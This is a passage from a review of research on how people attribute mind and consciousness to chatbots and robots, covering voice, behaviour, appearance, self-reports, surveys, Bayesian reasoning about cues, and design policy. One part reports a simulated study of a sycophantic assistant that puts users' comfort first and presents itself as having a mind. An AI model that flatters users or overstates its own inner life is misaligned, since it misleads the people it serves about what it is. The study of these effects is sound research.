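At the end, participants rated how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. Forty-six per cent chose one of the top two points on the five-point scale, and 9% chose the lowest. Participants had just spent a long time looking for signs of consciousness in its writing, which may have raised their ratings.

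People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, gave higher ratings of this overall likelihood (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that attributions also rose with familiarity in Colombatto and Fleming's survey. But *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Martina Mara and others in which people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised a language model less. Correlations like these can't show whether using chatbots makes them seem more conscious, or whether people who already sense a mind in them use them more. But they make it unsafe to assume that the effect of a chatbot's words will wear off as people get used to it.

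Developers have a lot of control over these words. When someone asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 whether it was conscious, it said it was not and that it had no "self" behind the screen. Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that many current systems give similar answers, very likely because of how developers train them. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that such training could lead people to attribute less consciousness to these systems, because it removes claims about feelings. It may not remove every cue, though. Comșa points out that Gemini used the word "I" to deny having a self.

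### Changing the voice and the body separately

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, tested whether a machine's voice or its body has more influence on how human-like it seems. They analysed the answers of 785 people, each of whom watched a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or Epi, a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. It always said the same things, but in one of four voices: a recorded human voice, a modern AI-generated voice, an older and obviously artificial text-to-speech voice, or the human voice edited to sound robotic. Thirty-two people complained that the edited voice was unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

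People rated Otto as more human-like with the human and AI-generated voices than with the older artificial voice. Judging by the test statistics that Haresamudram and colleagues report, the voice explained about 13% of the variation in these ratings, once the effect of the body is set aside, while the body explained about 1%. Unexpectedly, people rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the robot.

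This is good evidence that a voice can matter more than a body, at least for the voices and bodies tested. A more lifelike robot might have done better than Epi, and Haresamudram and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physical robots with voices seemed more human-like than voice-only assistants.

The results are weaker evidence about attributed mind, because the ratings came from the same human-likeness questionnaire that Mara and colleagues used in their meta-analysis. Participants also rated Otto's intelligence, which is closer to agency, but neither the voice nor the body significantly affected those ratings. A natural voice may therefore make a machine sound more like a person without making it seem cleverer. Otto's words never changed, so the experiment tested the effect of how a machine sounds but not of what it says.

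### Changing how a robot behaves

In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) kept the robot the same and changed its manner. They made three videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, gives a man an attention test. The friendly Pepper gestures as it talks, uses informal language and says things like "good job". The authoritarian one stares at the man throughout and tells him that time is running out. The neutral one looks away and gives no feedback.

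Each of the 146 participants watched two of these videos and then chose which robot had more of each of the 18 capacities from Gray and colleagues' 2007 survey. The table shows how many participants chose the friendly robot for some of these capacities.

| Capacity | Chose friendly over neutral (60 people) | Chose friendly over authoritarian (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 82% | 79% |
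| Thought | 75% | 81% |
| Planning | 57% | 63% |
| Memory | 60% | 49% |
| Rage | 22% | 9% |

A friendly manner made Pepper seem better able to think and to enjoy things, but the differences for planning and memory were not statistically significant. The authoritarian robot also seemed more conscious than the neutral one (77% chose it), so a machine does not have to be pleasant to seem conscious.

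Participants had to choose one of the two robots every time, even if they thought neither had the capacity. When asked which was more capable of hunger, 88% chose the friendly robot over the neutral one. Cucciniello and colleagues suggest that people link hunger with positive states such as desire and excitement. A simpler explanation is that people with no real opinion chose the robot they liked better, which could also have inflated the other figures. The robots' eyes also differed in colour (yellow, white and red), so behaviour was not the only difference between them.

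Other experiments have found weaker effects. Cucciniello and colleagues mention one in which the mind people attributed to a humanoid robot did not differ significantly between its socially engaged and competitive versions. They also cite Wallkötter and others (2020), who found that a robot's behaviour influenced attributed mind in virtual settings but not in real ones, which is a reason for caution about results that come only from videos.

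In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026) found that people attributed different mental capacities to the same agent depending on how it behaved. They built a small wobbling agent out of gelatin, with thin arms and eyes drawn in edible ink, and showed 1,094 people two videos of it with a person. In one video it held a spoken conversation, and in the other it responded with baby-like sounds. People attributed more agency to it when it talked and more experience when it made baby sounds, and both differences were large. Liking cannot easily explain this result, because participants who simply favoured one version should have given it higher ratings on both measures. The agent's movements also differed between the videos, so its voice may not account for the whole effect.

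### Watching films with a robot

Agnieszka Wykowska's research group at the Italian Institute of Technology has studied whether a robot's behaviour affects how far people take the intentional stance towards it, which means explaining its actions by beliefs and desires. Participants were in the same room as the robot, iCub, a child-sized humanoid with a face and moving eyes.

They measured this with the InStance Test, introduced in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* The test has 34 short picture stories about iCub. For each story, people move a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as a malfunction or a calibration, and a mental one. Scores run from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

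*Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run in Italy and repeated in Singapore, with 172 people in all. Participants answered half of the test, watched three short documentary clips beside iCub, then answered the other half. For some of them, iCub behaved like a companion. It introduced itself, asked their name, made eye contact, and reacted to the clips with sounds and expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. For the others, it said it was calibrating its motors, made no eye contact, and beeped at the moments in the clips when the companion version showed emotion.

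| Country | Behaviour of iCub | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Italy | Machine-like | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.9 | 43.0 |

Scores rose significantly only after iCub behaved in a human-like way. The rise in Singapore was about half as large as in Italy, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. iCub looked the same to everyone, so its appearance cannot explain why one group changed and the other did not. This is stronger evidence than the Pepper videos, because people met a real robot and the researchers could compare each person's answers before and after the meeting.

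The experiment does not show which part of the behaviour mattered, because the companion version differed in its conversation, eye contact, voice and emotional reactions at once. The effect was also moderate. In Singapore, the average participant still leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations after watching films with a robot that had seemed moved by them.

As in Kopecka and Such's study, explaining a robot's actions in mental terms is weak evidence that people think it has a mind. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes an online study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks. Banks assigned 469 people to one of four agents, three AIs and one human, all called Ray. She used standard tests of whether people credit someone with beliefs and intentions, such as asking them to explain why Ray told a white lie. People's explanations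 often implied that a human-like AI had mental states, but these explanations did not correlate with whether people said, when asked directly, that Ray had a mind. The film study may therefore show a change in how people naturally talk about iCub more than in what they think it is.

Another of the group's experiments tested whether a robot's eye contact affects how people follow its gaze. iCub first looked towards one of two screens at random, and participants then had to identify a letter that appeared on one of them. Participants in both Italy and Singapore responded faster when the letter appeared where iCub was looking. This advantage was about 14 milliseconds in Italy and 17 in Singapore if iCub had just made eye contact with them, but 5 and 11 milliseconds if it had avoided their eyes. The robot's eyes were the same in both cases, so the difference came from its behaviour. Marchesi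 and colleagues note that eye contact had no such effect when the robot's face appeared only as a picture on a screen, so experiments with still pictures may miss much of the effect of a robot's gaze. However, following a robot's gaze is not the same as attributing a mind to it.

### Whether looks come first

Researchers who stress appearance can reply that people see a robot before they hear it speak or watch it act, so its looks give them their first idea of what it is. Broadbent and colleagues similarly write that a human-like appearance leads people to expect human-like attributes. Later behaviour might only adjust a judgement that people have largely formed from the robot's appearance.

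The best support for this reply comes from *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine* (Abubshait and Wiese, 2017), which varied looks and behaviour in the same experiment. Blending a robot's face with a man's produced two faces, one 80% human and the other 20% human. On each trial, a student saw a face on a screen look left or right, then identified a letter that appeared on one side. The faces looked towards the letter's side 80% of the time for about half of the 63 students, and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the rest.

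Before the task, students rated the more human face 6.2 out of 8 for having a mind and the more robotic one 3.1. Afterwards, the ratings were 5.3 and 3.6. How reliably the faces looked in the right direction had no significant effect on either set of ratings, but it did affect how strongly the students followed the faces' gaze. When a face looked towards the letter, students responded 26 milliseconds faster if the faces were usually right and 15 milliseconds faster if they were not. The kind of face made no difference to this effect.

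Both halves of this result are uncertain. Abubshait and Wiese warn that the ratings probably measured how human each face looked, not whether students thought it had a mind. Students may have followed the reliable gaze simply because it was useful, as they might follow an arrow. The faces' behaviour was also limited to eye movements, without speech or displays of emotion. Even so, the gap between the two faces' ratings shrank from about 3.0 points to 1.7 over the task. This could be because first impressions fade, or because students tend to give less extreme ratings the second time.

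Guingrich and Graziano also describe an experiment by Stein and others (2020) that compared a text chatbot with a humanoid robot. The researchers showed 134 German speakers either the chatbot Cleverbot or a robot with a computer-rendered woman's face, and described the system as running on either a simple algorithm or a complex one with empathy and emotions. People attributed more mental capacities to the robot than to the chatbot, whichever description they read.

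This counts against the idea that a face adds little once people know what a system can do. It is weaker evidence about speech and behaviour, because describing a machine's abilities is different from demonstrating them. Cleverbot was also much worse at conversation than current language models, so a comparison with one of those could turn out differently.

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that Epi seemed less human-like than the speaker because its body made people expect more than it could deliver. If so, appearance mattered because it set the standard for everything else. But we would then expect the gap between robot and speaker to be widest with the artificial voice, which falls furthest short of what a human-like body suggests. The gap was about the same whichever voice Otto had. People may have been disappointed by something else, such as how little the robot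 moved, or they may just have disliked its design.

Shimoyama and colleagues cite a study in which a robot's actions changed how much agency people attributed to it, while its appearance made no significant difference. Cucciniello and colleagues cite another in which people's impressions of a humanoid robot changed mainly after they first interacted with it, so first impressions based on looks may not last long.

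The two sides disagree partly because they describe different stages of contact with a machine. Appearance has its clearest effect on people who have only seen the machine, as in most experiments with pictures. Behaviour affects what people think after they have interacted with it, and results with the gelatin agent suggest that behaviour also affects which kind of mind they see. The later judgement probably matters more for a product that someone uses every day, but no experiment here followed people for long enough to show that.

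### Simulated users

In November 2026, Yan and colleagues reported a study of how attributions of mind arise during a conversation. They used language models to play both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations. The simulated users had different personalities, and the assistant was neutral, supportive of the user's independence, or sycophantic, meaning that it put the user's comfort first and went along with them. In half of the assistant conditions, the assistant also had five facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions.

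An automated classifier, which the researchers checked against two trained people, then marked each message in which a user treated the assistant as having a mind, such as by asking "What do you think?" It marked about 34% of user messages.

The assistant's style made almost no difference to that figure. The sycophantic assistant presented itself as having a mind 15 percentage points more often than the neutral one, but the simulated users treated it as having a mind only 1 point more often, which was not a significant difference. Memory raised how often users treated the assistant as having a mind by 9 points when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played the user and by 4 points with GPT-6-luna. It had no clear effect with the other two models that played users. Part of the increase came from users asking how the assistant knew something about them, which the classifier counted as treating it as a knower.

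The result for style comes from simulated users, so it cannot show that people would react in the same way. Yan and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe for people. They cite a parallel study of simulated and human users in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the humans, so their own simulation may well underestimate the effect of an assistant's style. The results also varied between simulated users, as those for memory show. The result for style seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, whose participants found an AI more conscious when it wrote about its own feelings. But Kang and colleagues asked people for a judgement, whereas Yan and colleagues' classifier recorded what users wrote, and someone can ask a chatbot what it thinks without supposing that it thinks anything.

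The memory result is still worth testing with people. A chatbot that mentions where someone works, weeks after being told, might seem to know them in a way that a single warm reply does not convey.

### When a robot can hold a real conversation

Nearly all the robots in these experiments followed a script. An experimenter triggered iCub's greetings, which an actor had recorded, and a computer played the gelatin agent's lines from audio files. The researchers created Epi's conversation with the woman planning her holiday by editing the sound and pictures together afterwards. Scripts let every participant see the same thing, but they also limit what a robot can say. A robot that cannot respond to an unexpected question soon reveals that it is following a script.

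General-purpose language models can now control robots, so a robot with a face, a voice and a gaze can also produce the cues that Kang and colleagues found in text. It could say that it enjoyed a film, explain why when asked, and bring the film up again the next day. Its conversation might meet the expectations that a human-like face creates, which would remove one reason why such a face can be a disadvantage. But its speech could also create expectations that its physical abilities don't meet, for example if it talks like an adult but struggles to pick up a cup.

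Researchers do not know how strongly these cues affect people in combination. An experiment could test four versions of one robot, with or without a human-like face, and with or without statements about its feelings. If the face and the statements each raised attributed experience by one point and the two together raised it by two, researchers could estimate the effect of a new design by adding up the effects of its parts. If the two together raised it by four, experiments that test one cue at a time would badly underestimate how much mind people attribute to a talking humanoid. In *Talking body*, the effects of voice and body added up, but the experiment changed only how the voice sounded, not what it said, and it measured human-likeness rather than attributed mind.

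## When an attribution of mind is too high, and whether the ratings show it

People may still attribute too little mind to a machine after a face or voice has raised their estimate. To judge whether an attribution is too high, researchers could compare users' beliefs with the best available estimate of what machines can do and feel. They could also check whether people's beliefs change in response to a cue that carries no information about the machine. Such a change would be a mistake whatever the truth about machine minds.

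### How far the public is from AI researchers

It is easier to tell whether people attribute too much agency to a robot than too much experience, because engineers can test what the robot remembers or plans. Comșa argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI systems are conscious, because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted and the existing theories can imply opposite conclusions about the same system. The closest thing to a standard for experience is what informed people think is likely.

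Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. By "subjective experience" they meant having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things and can feel, for example, pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI systems with such experience existed in May 2024, when the survey took place, or would exist by a later date. The table shows their median answers.

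| Date | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

If the researchers are right about 2024, the typical American's estimate was five times too high, though only by four percentage points. The researchers differed from one another by far more than that. Their average was about 12%, well above their median, because some of them gave much higher figures. The public's average was about 16%. When Dreksler and colleagues combined each person's answers into a single forecast, the two groups did not differ significantly.

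AI researchers are also not specialists in consciousness. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) cites a survey of 247 people recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025. Only 6% chose current AI systems as a group with some conscious members, while 39% chose future AI systems. The survey had no "undecided" option. The 6% can't be compared directly with the AI researchers' 1%, which is a probability rather than a share of people, but both figures suggest that most informed people doubted that the AI systems of the time were conscious. Both surveys predate the current models.

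These estimates are difficult to apply to robots with faces. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that any AI system had experiences, whereas most studies of robots ask how much a particular robot can feel. Jennie, the robotic puppy, averaged 17 out of 100 for experience in Ladak and colleagues' study. Someone who gives it 17 might think there is a 17% chance that it feels anything, or might be certain that it feels a little. Only the first kind of answer could be compared with the researchers' 1%.

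In the survey, most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the abilities in the survey. As AI systems get better at such work, the public may therefore attribute more experience to them while researchers see only better performance, and the two groups' views could move further apart.

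### Cues that carry no evidence

A person can make a mistake about a machine's mind even if nobody knows whether it has one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how. In terms of odds, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue given mind) / P(cue given no mind)

The prior odds are the odds, before the person notices the cue, that the machine has a mind, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction on the right is the probability of the cue if the machine has a mind, divided by its probability if the machine does not. If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds should stay the same.

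Suppose someone glues plastic eyes onto a robot vacuum cleaner. They would do this just as readily whether or not the vacuum cleaner had a mind, so the ratio is 1. Now suppose that seeing the eyes raises a visitor's estimate of the chance that the vacuum cleaner has a mind from 5% to 10%. The visitor's odds rise from 5/95 (about 0.053) to 10/90 (about 0.111), which is a factor of about 2.1. The visitor has therefore treated the eyes as about twice as likely on a machine with a mind as on one without.

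The visitor's final estimate of 10% might be too high or too low, but the eyes were no reason to change the estimate. The size of the error is also easy to miss when the starting estimate is low, because a visitor who started at 1% and gave the eyes the same weight would reach only about 2%.

Researchers can use a randomised experiment to find errors in how people attribute mind without first settling whether machines are conscious. If they decide by chance who sees a robot with eyes and who sees it without them, the robot's mind, or lack of one, is the same for both groups. The groups should also hold similar views beforehand, apart from chance differences. If the group that saw eyes then gives the robot a 10% chance of having a mind, on average, and the other group gives it 5%, at most one of these averages can be right. The experiment can't show which, if either, is right. If the robot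 did feel something, the people who saw it without eyes might be further from the truth.

A participant in such an experiment might still be reasoning sensibly. Outside the laboratory, a company may put its most expressive face on its most advanced robot, so someone who sees a face could reasonably expect better software. The researchers who studied robot eyes suspected a similar reason for the slightly higher ratings of robots with screens. That expectation is a better reason to attribute more agency than more feeling, since advanced software may plan well without feeling anything.

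Researchers could tell participants that a coin toss decided which robots got eyes, so that having eyes would not suggest better software. Broadbent's study of the blood pressure robot came fairly close to this, because participants knew they were seeing three versions of one robot. The faces still raised participants' ratings, which is hard to explain as an inference about better software.

### The reverse mirror test

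Words are a more complicated cue than glued-on eyes. When a person says "I feel uneasy", the feeling normally helps to cause the statement. Khadangi points out that a language model learns from text by people who had feelings, so it could produce the same sentence without having any. This training makes a model without a mind more likely to produce the sentence, which brings the ratio in Bayes' theorem closer to 1. Suppose a model with feelings would produce it 95% of the time and a model without them 90% of the time. Someone who started with a 5% credence that the model has feelings should then raise it only to about 5.3% after reading the sentence.

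Khadangi adds that developers may choose a cue because people take it as a sign of mind. The better they do this, the more convincing the machine becomes and the less its cues reveal about what is inside it. But the ratio need not be exactly 1, so this supports giving a machine's statements little weight rather than ignoring them.

In September 2026, Khadangi proposed a "reverse mirror test" based on this reasoning. In the original mirror test, researchers see whether an animal uses a mirror to investigate its own body. Khadangi's version tests whether people see too much of themselves in a machine. Observers would judge the same language model under four conditions. The model would avoid words such as "I" in the first, be allowed to use them in the second, also have a continuing life story in the third, and be encouraged to describe uncertainty, fear and self-reflection in the fourth. If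 observers thought the model much more likely to be conscious in some conditions than in others, the difference would come from how they attribute consciousness and would not be evidence that the model had become more conscious.

This part of the test works like randomly adding eyes to a robot, but it gives a weaker guarantee that nothing else has changed. Plastic eyes don't change the robot's software. A model that writes about its fears runs the same program as one that doesn't, but it performs different computations. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on computation could argue that this difference matters. Researchers could avoid this objection by taking a finished conversation and changing only the name, picture or voice that accompanies it.

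The other part of the test keeps the machine's words the same and changes what produces them. One version would run as a series of replaceable processes with an external memory. Another would learn continuously, so that each decision permanently changed how it made later ones. Khadangi considers this difference important because of a theory that a conscious subject must be a continuing process that inherits the consequences of its earlier decisions. People who reject the theory have no reason to think the second version is more likely to be conscious, but they can still accept the part of the test that changes only how the machine presents itself, since that part doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

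### What the Kaspar ratings mean

In Gray and Wegner's experiment, seeing the robot Kaspar's face raised the average rating of its capacity to feel by 0.41 points, from 1.30 to 1.71. Psychologists often divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The standard deviations here were 0.91 with the face and 0.64 without it, or about 0.79 combined. Dividing 0.41 by 0.79 gives a medium-sized effect of about 0.52.

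However, the same difference covers only about a tenth of the four-point range of the scale, which ran from 1 to 5. Both averages are also close to 1, which meant "not at all". The effect looks larger in standard deviations because most people in both groups gave similarly low answers. Someone could also say that the robot's perceived capacity to feel more than doubled, since the average rose from 0.30 to 0.71 points above the bottom of the scale. All of these descriptions are accurate, but only where the averages fall on the scale suggests how much feeling people thought Kaspar had.

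The averages also don't show how many people changed their minds. If a face made everybody slightly less certain that Kaspar felt nothing, the average would rise a little. It would rise by almost the same amount if one person in five moved up two points and nobody else moved. A company that sells companion robots to millions of people should care about the difference, because in the second case a substantial minority of its customers would have been strongly affected.

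People who talk to an AI system can also rate its capacity to feel as low. Banks and Li asked 46 people to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, an AI companion with a human-like on-screen avatar. Afterwards, they rated Jackie an average of 2.29 out of 7 for experience and 3.92 for agency. Before the conversation, they had rated AI in general 2.31 for experience. However, they were all first-time users of Jackie, and only two regularly used an AI companion, so the result may not apply to people who choose to talk to one every day.

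A small rise in attributed experience may also make little practical difference. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would have to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers surveyed. Someone whose confidence rose from 5% to 10% because of a robot's eyes would have made an error, but would still be far below that threshold.

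Low ratings can also miss some of the mind that people see in a machine. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) argues that people sometimes see a mind in nonliving things even though they would never attribute a plainly biological capacity such as hunger to them. A person could deny that a robot gets hungry and still feel that it is somehow emotional. In a large online survey, Takahashi and colleagues asked about minds less directly and found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, that corresponded to experience and agency. Researchers who ask only about pain and hunger might underestimate how much feeling people see in a machine.

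### Whether people mean what they tick

Two people can give a robot the same rating for fear but believe different things about the robot. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes several positions they might hold. A realist thinks the robot really is afraid. A fictionalist thinks it is afraid only within a story, as in Clark and Fischer's account of robots as depictions. A reductionist thinks "afraid" describes something nonmental, such as a program that makes the robot back away from stairs. Someone might also talk about fear simply because it helps predict what the robot will do.

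Datteri argues that attributing a mental state to a robot, in the ordinary sense, already means taking a position on whether that state exists. This contradicts many researchers' assumption that people can attribute a state without believing it is real. On Datteri's view, the reductionist who ticks "agree" on a questionnaire may not have attributed fear to the robot. Datteri therefore criticises researchers who treat questionnaire answers as a direct record of what people attribute.

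This matters for over-attribution because only the realist is clearly making a mistake if the robot feels nothing. To identify realists, researchers could ask a follow-up question, such as whether the robot is really afraid or only behaves as if it were. They can't rely on people's predictions of the robot's behaviour for this. Datteri quotes Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke as saying they know of no evidence that people predict a robot's behaviour differently if they believe its mental states are real.

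Even two direct questions about a robot's mind can give different impressions. Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people in total met or watched the same model of humanoid robot, which a hidden operator controlled. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot had each of 20 mental capacities. They also answered yes or no to whether it had a mind.

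Across the six studies, 516 people, or 53%, said that it did, but this figure may overstate how many attributed too much mind to it. Average ratings for the robot's capacity to feel ranged from 2.55 to 3.73 across the studies, below the midpoint of 4, so participants on average tended to disagree that it could feel. They gave it much higher ratings, between 4.59 and 5.53, for abilities such as moving on its own. Some of those who said yes may therefore have meant that the robot could perceive things and act, which in some sense it could, although a person was secretly controlling it.

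People's ratings of the robot's capacity to feel were still the best predictor of whether they said it had a mind. For each extra point on that rating, the odds of a yes were 1.76 times as high, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to about 64%. The figure for abilities such as perceiving and moving was 1.40, and ratings of social and moral abilities did not significantly predict the answer. Koban and Banks can't tell whether people decided that the robot had a mind because it seemed to feel, or decided that it had a mind and then adjusted their ratings to match.

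The proportion who said yes also varied between studies, from 38% to 70%. Differences in how much feeling people saw in the robot do not fully explain this, since the 70% group rated it 2.68 for feeling, slightly lower than the 38% group's 3.01. The two groups came from different populations. The 70% group had watched the robot in tests of whether it seemed to understand other people's mental states, while the 38% group had watched it behave morally or immorally. The number of people who think a robot has a mind may therefore depend heavily on what they have just seen it do.

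### Whether implicit measures agree with explicit ones

Koban and Banks's results are sometimes relevant to debates about implicit and explicit attribution but can't settle them, because both measures relied on what people reported. Other researchers have compared people's reports with their behaviour or brain activity. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that these sources of evidence sometimes conflict. They also found that people generally attribute more mental states to robots than to computers, and more to humans than to robots, though this seems to depend on how socially the machine behaves.

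*An Implicit, Non-Verbal Measure of Belief Attribution to Robots* (2020) compared a verbal measure with a nonverbal one. In its preliminary results, the two did not always match, possibly because people rationalise their answers when they have to put them into words.

Banks and Li suggest that people may see a mind in a machine while interacting with it, even if they would deny this at other times. They also cite evidence that most implicit signs of mind attribution do not match what people say when asked directly, except for signs that people see feelings in the machine. If so, implicit and explicit measures may agree best on experience, the dimension that matters most for moral concern.

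A mismatch between implicit and explicit measures doesn't prove that people hold a hidden belief. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* notes that a weak correlation between the two may come from the limits of the implicit association test, which sets two categories against each other even if people don't think of them as opposites. Researchers also can't say whether a faster pairing of eyes with words about feeling, or a mindless "thank you", attributes too much mind, because only a person's considered belief can be compared with what experts think. Such reactions can still show that a cue has an effect.

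### The risk of attributing too little

Removing robots' human-like cues could prevent mistakes with little moral harm if robots feel nothing, but it could make people ignore the feelings of any machines that had them. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) imagine an AI system with all the interests and emotions of an adult human, housed in a bland box with a text-only screen. It wants to live, but when a user is about to delete it, it can only display a message that deletion will cancel its ongoing tasks and ask whether to continue. They think many users might press yes for a trivial reason, even if told that the box was a person.

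Some evidence suggests that people would respond to such cues. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Ladak and others with 1,163 participants. A physical body, emotional expression, helpful behaviour and independent decision-making all increased participants' moral consideration for AI. The box has no body and couldn't express emotion, whatever it felt.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designers should build AI systems to prompt emotional reactions that fit the systems' actual capacities and moral status. For example, a sophisticated tool should not have a cute face that makes people feel deep empathy for it, and a system that deserves human-like treatment should not look like a box. The kind of reaction should also fit, so a system that feels joy should not scream as if in agony. They allow exceptions for fiction and role play, where people can grieve for a character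 and then return to their ordinary beliefs.

Their proposal covers emotions as well as beliefs because people's emotional reactions to a robot may not match what they believe about it. For example, the owner of a robot with an expressive face might believe a label stating that it is not sentient, give it the lowest possible rating for experience, and still feel unable to switch it off. The low rating would not reflect the emotional reaction that affects the owner's behaviour.

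*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that designers can match people's reactions to a system's moral status only if they can assess that status with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel has also proposed that developers should, where possible, avoid creating systems whose moral standing is radically unclear. That would make emotional alignment easier, but developers may not be able to tell in advance which systems to avoid.

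Schwitzgebel and Sebo reply that a design can reflect uncertainty. Systems that are more likely to matter morally could have more features such as faces and voices, and a system that probably has agency but probably not sentience could have a design that suggests only agency. This is sensible in principle, but nobody knows how to build a face that makes people think there is a 5% chance that a robot feels something. A design that produced the right reaction on average could also mislead many users, because Kang and colleagues found that people respond differently to the same cue.

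If companies did follow the policy, a face would become evidence that a system could feel. Suppose that 60% of the systems that could feel had faces, compared with 20% of those that could not. The ratio in Bayes' theorem would be 3, and someone who gave a system a 5% chance of being able to feel would be right to raise it to about 14% on seeing a face. But this would work only while companies followed the policy, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge that companies have reasons not to. A company might add emotional cues to exploit users' attachment, or remove them to avoid regulation. If enough companies did so, faces would again be weak evidence of whether a system could feel.

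Designers could also encourage the mistaken idea that only human-like beings matter. An AI system might be able to copy itself or restore its memory from a backup, so its deletion might not mean what death means to a person. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that systems with possible moral status could combine familiar features, such as a face and voice, with unfamiliar ones, such as shifting, amorphous parts. They accept that people might find the result uncanny.

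## Whether expressive designs that do not look human lower attributed mind

People working beside a robot need to know whether it has registered an instruction, what it will do next and whether it is stuck, and a face can show this at a glance. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think that a sophisticated tool should not have a cute face. An expressive design that does not look human would show the same information in other ways, such as motion or light. If human features cause people to attribute too much mind to robots, designers could remove those features and still make robots that people can understand.

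Some earlier evidence supports this, since people attributed less mind to robots without eyes or a face. Other evidence suggests the reduction may be small. Attributed mind hardly changed between the two robot heads that Martini and colleagues used, and people often explained even a plain one-armed robot's actions in mental terms. Nearly all of this evidence concerns how robots look. A robot that communicates without a face will probably have to move, flash or make sounds more than an ordinary machine does, and those signals could also lead people to attribute a mind to it.

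### The principle that a robot's machine nature should be visible

Part of the case for such designs is ethical. In 2010, two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a retreat where a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences wrote five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published the rules in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The fourth is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent.

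Boden and colleagues were thinking of robot toys that keep company with people who cannot look after a pet. Once an owner is attached to the toy, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires and charge the owner for meeting them. To prevent this, they want anyone who owns or interacts with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They suggest a visible bar code, or a database where a parent could look up what a toy robot does.

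This rule does not prohibit faces. According to the commentary, it is sometimes desirable for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, so a robot with a human face and an honest database entry could comply. But the entry might not change how people react to the face. The participants who rated Broadbent's blood pressure robot already knew it was a robot, and its faces still raised their ratings. A designer who wants people to see that something is a machine without looking it up would need to go further than the rule does.

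The group found this rule the hardest to word. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether it correctly describes the nature of robots.

### Apple's lamp

Apple's robotic desk lamp is one of the most developed examples of an expressive machine without a human form. *ELEGNT* (Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues, 2025) describes the lamp, which has a jointed arm and a plastic lampshade that holds a light, a projector and a camera, and can listen and speak. The paper contrasts the lamp with robots shaped like people or animals, and mentions a more abstract design, the Greeting Machine, in which a small ball rolls over a larger dome. Even simple movements of approach and avoidance can express a robot's intentions and give people positive or negative experiences.

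Hu and colleagues describe what they want from the lamp's movements with a formula:

total utility = *F*(τ) + γ*E*(τ)

Here τ is the path the lamp takes, *F* is how well that path achieves the task, *E* is how well it expresses things such as attention or emotion, and γ is the weight given to expression. If γ is zero, only the task counts. Researchers and animators designed the movements by hand, so the formula describes their aim more than their method.

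The study compared a lamp's functional and expressive movements in six situations. To remind someone to drink, the functional lamp points at a cup of water, lights up and speaks. The expressive lamp also pushes the cup towards the person and turns to face them before it speaks. When someone asks the lamp to reach a place too far away, the functional version tries, stops and reports the error. The expressive version hesitates first, stretches as if making an effort, then turns back to the person and shakes its head.

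Twenty-one people from the researchers' own organisation watched videos of both versions and rated each from 0 to 100 on six statements. These covered how human-like and intelligent the lamp seemed, whether it had emotion or character, how engaging and connected the interaction seemed, and whether the viewer would want to use it. The average rating was 56 for the expressive lamp and 29 for the functional one. The difference was statistically significant on all six statements, and was clearest for character and least clear for intelligence.

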